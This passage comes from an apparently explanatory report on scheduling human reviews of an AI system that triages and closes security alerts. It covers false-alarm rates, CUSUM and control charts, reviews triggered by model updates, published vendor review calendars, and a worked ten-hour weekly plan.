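For very rare errors, counting the cases between errors is even simpler. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* quote an example in which an intensive care unit plotted the days between catheter infections, because this had a better chance of detecting a change in rare events than conventional charts. If one closure in 1,000 is normally a missed attack, the chance that the next one turns up within 50 reviews is 4.9%, but it rises to 64% if a fault has raised the rate to 2%. A second missed attack within 50 random reviews of the first therefore justifies an immediate investigation.

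### False alarms from repeated checks

Repeated checks will eventually produce an alarm even if nothing is wrong. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Hubig and colleagues note that the probability of an alarm from a CUSUM chart also approaches 100% the longer the chart runs.

Planning is easier with the average time between false alarms. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that the average number of checks before a false alarm is at least 1/α if each check has a false-alarm chance of at most α, whatever the earlier results were. Separate random samples meet this condition if the baseline is known. Rolling averages generally don't, because consecutive windows share most of their data. If each check meets the α limit only when earlier results are ignored, the guaranteed average falls to 1/(2α) + 1/2, which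 at α = 5% is 10.5 checks instead of 20.

Each separate chart adds its own false alarms. A team that checks 12 alert types every week at α = 5% should expect a false alarm roughly every 12 days. If it can tolerate only two a year, it has to set α at 2 ÷ (12 × 52), or about 0.3%, and real faults will take longer to detect. When an alarm goes off, the team should first draw another random sample from the affected alert type. This takes a few hours and avoids changing a prompt that was working.

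The team can also vary the time between reviews, whereas ISO's switching rules change how strict the inspection is. *A Variable Sampling Interval Synthetic Xbar Chart for the Process Mean* describes charts with a warning limit inside the control limit. If a result falls between the two limits, the next sample follows sooner than usual, and if it falls inside the warning limit, the next sample can wait longer. A SOC that reviews weekly could therefore review again the day after a doubtful result.

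### Events that should trigger a review

Some events make a fault so much more likely that the team shouldn't wait for the next date on the calendar.

| Event | What to review at once |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or stored lesson | The regression set before release, then a random sample of the new version's first closures |
| New, changed or broken log source | Closures that relied on the source since it last worked properly |
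| Confirmed missed attack | Closures with the same cause, and earlier alerts about the same accounts and machines |
| Sudden shift in the closure rate | Random closures from the alert types whose rate changed |

Reviewing 150 randomly chosen closures after a model update gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of closures. The content platform's experience supports checking after every update. The models it tested differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they found, so it tests each new version against cases with known labels.

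Vendors may change a model without telling anyone, so scheduled tests are still necessary. AiSOC, an open-source project, runs quick checks on every proposed code change and tests its live AI agents weekly on 200 incidents. The quick checks don't call a language model, and AiSOC labels their results separately from the agents' performance. Only the weekly test could reveal a silent change by the model's provider, and a resulting fault could go unnoticed for up to a week.

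Software should check for broken log sources, for example by comparing the number of records from each source with the same hour a week earlier. Bugal suggests testing whether applications still produce useful logs under heavy load. He also says that collecting logs almost immediately may be better than waiting 15 minutes for critical systems. The delay matters for AI triage because a system that judges an alert within a minute may search before the decisive records arrive and find nothing, even if the source's daily count is normal.

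The closure rate is useful because the team can calculate it without labeling any cases. If the AI normally closes 90% of 1,000 daily alerts, the control limits are about 87% and 93%. The actual rate will vary more than this, since one noisy detection rule can change the mix of alerts overnight. The team should therefore set the limits from its own past days and chart the main alert types separately. Expel has long monitored workload with similar tools, using change-point analysis to tell when the average number of alerts changed and control charts to check whether alert management is stable. The closure rate can stay steady even as the AI gets worse, because the AI may close more attacks while escalating more harmless alerts.

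### Published review calendars

Security companies have published quite different schedules, and none of the sources below compares its interval with another.

| Source | Schedule | What it offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Hencinski, for Expel | Every day, covering every shift | A record of pass rates since March 2020, but no trial of another interval |
| Bortoluzzi, for InfoGuard | Random selection each calendar week, critical cases more often | No results |
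| Tevet, for Intezer | Weekly validation of a random 5% of alerts | A claimed margin of error, which concerns the sample size |
| *AI Decision Review Guidelines* | Daily spot checks, weekly reviews by theme, a review after each significant incident that involved AI | No sample sizes or results |
| PCQuest, quoting Bugal of Sophos | Particular attention in the first 90–180 days | Professional judgement |

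Expel's daily checks could catch a breakdown quickly, while the guidelines' weekly reviews by theme give analysts enough similar cases to recognise a pattern. Wirespeed, another security vendor, recommends starting with daily or weekly batches depending on volume. This is sensible, since a team with ten closures a day would learn little from a daily sample. Dropzone AI tracks rolling averages over several periods and watches for sudden and lasting changes after each update. It says analysts audit samples "periodically" but doesn't give an interval.

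Bugal's advice makes sense because a team knows least about the AI's errors in its first months of use. But a fixed period of closer review can leave the team overconfident if the system changes later. A new model installed on day 200 is as untested in that SOC as the original was on day one, so closer review should restart after a major change.

Elastic hardly uses fixed review intervals. Analysts in its own SOC must choose a reason whenever they close a case, and a dashboard compares that reason with the AI's verdict. Elastic reports that the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 92% after the team gave it more context, such as the reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. The comparison catches visible errors quickly and takes no extra work. But analysts see the verdict first, and Elastic has added a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct in one click. The 92%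 therefore measures how often analysts agree with the AI, and it could stay high even if they began to approve wrong verdicts. A SOC that uses this method still needs some blind reviews.

PwC and Expel both promote AI review of all work and say that it catches problems sooner. Checking everything removes the wait for a wrong closure to be sampled, but neither company reports how much sooner its AI reviewer finds problems.

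Official guidance doesn't settle how often to review. Rao and colleagues leave open whether time or events should determine the schedule. They note that a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, sets continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies, but one of their workshop participants asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* is more specific, though only about alert thresholds and baselines, which it recommends recalibrating at set intervals, for example monthly or quarterly, and after events such as model updates. A SOC should also check its sector's rules and its customer contracts for required intervals.

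Legally required reviews can still happen late. German hospitals must submit each year's quality data by the end of the following February, and the authorities then compare each hospital's annual average with a national target. Hubig and colleagues report that up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any intervention, and that annual averages hide trends within the year.

### A calendar for ten reviewer hours a week

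Suppose a team has ten reviewer hours a week for an AI system that closes 1,000 alerts a day. Each blind review takes ten minutes, so the team could review at most 60 of the 7,000 weekly closures. It also needs time to settle disagreements and respond to unexpected events. One reasonable division is:

| When | Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Check the dashboard for closure rates, failed searches and silent log sources | 0.5 |
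| Every working day | Blind review of six random closures made since the last review | 5 |
| Once a week | Second reviews, coding of causes and a check of the CUSUM | 1 |
| Once a week | Six closures of one alert type, with a different type each week | 1 |
| Once a week | Plant three seeded attacks and check the AI's verdicts | 0.5 |
| When an event occurs | Reserve for about 12 extra reviews | 2 |

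Only the 30 random closures go into the CUSUM and the overall error rate, because cases chosen for other reasons would distort both. Monday's sample should include closures from the weekend. If any of the reserve is left by Friday, the team can use it to review closures where no search returned a record.

If a fault makes 2% of closures wrong, random review takes about 12 days on average to detect it, and more than 200 closures are wrong by then. Doing all 30 of the week's random reviews on one day would hardly change this. But if a breakdown makes 20% of closures wrong, spreading the reviews across the week cuts the mean delay from 3.5 days to about 1.2, which is reason enough to do it.

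If 1% of closures normally contain an error and a fault raises this to 3%, the CUSUM with a limit of 2.25 needs about four and a half weeks to detect the change. It gives a false alarm roughly every 40 weeks. The random reviews provide very little evidence about missed attacks, because if one closure in 1,000 hides an attack, reviewers would find one about every 33 weeks. The seeded attacks provide evidence sooner. The team will have planted 60 after 20 weeks, and if the AI catches them all, that is enough to show a miss rate below 5% for those types of attack.

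In the week after a model change, the team should spend all ten hours on random reviews of the new version's closures. Sixty reviews have only a 70% chance of revealing a fault that affects 2% of closures, so the team should continue the extra reviews into a second and third week or let the new model handle only a few alert types at first. The normal schedule would produce about 390 random reviews in Bugal's first 90 days and about 770 in 180 days. Even if reviewers found no missed attacks in 770 reviews, the true rate could still be up to about four per 1,000 closures, by the rule of three.

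To find the 2% fault in 2.5 days, as in the first example, the team would need 20 random reviews every day, or about 23 hours a week. If the team can't spare those hours, it can let the AI close fewer alerts. Halving the closures wouldn't shorten the delay, but it would halve the number of wrong closures made before the fault is found.
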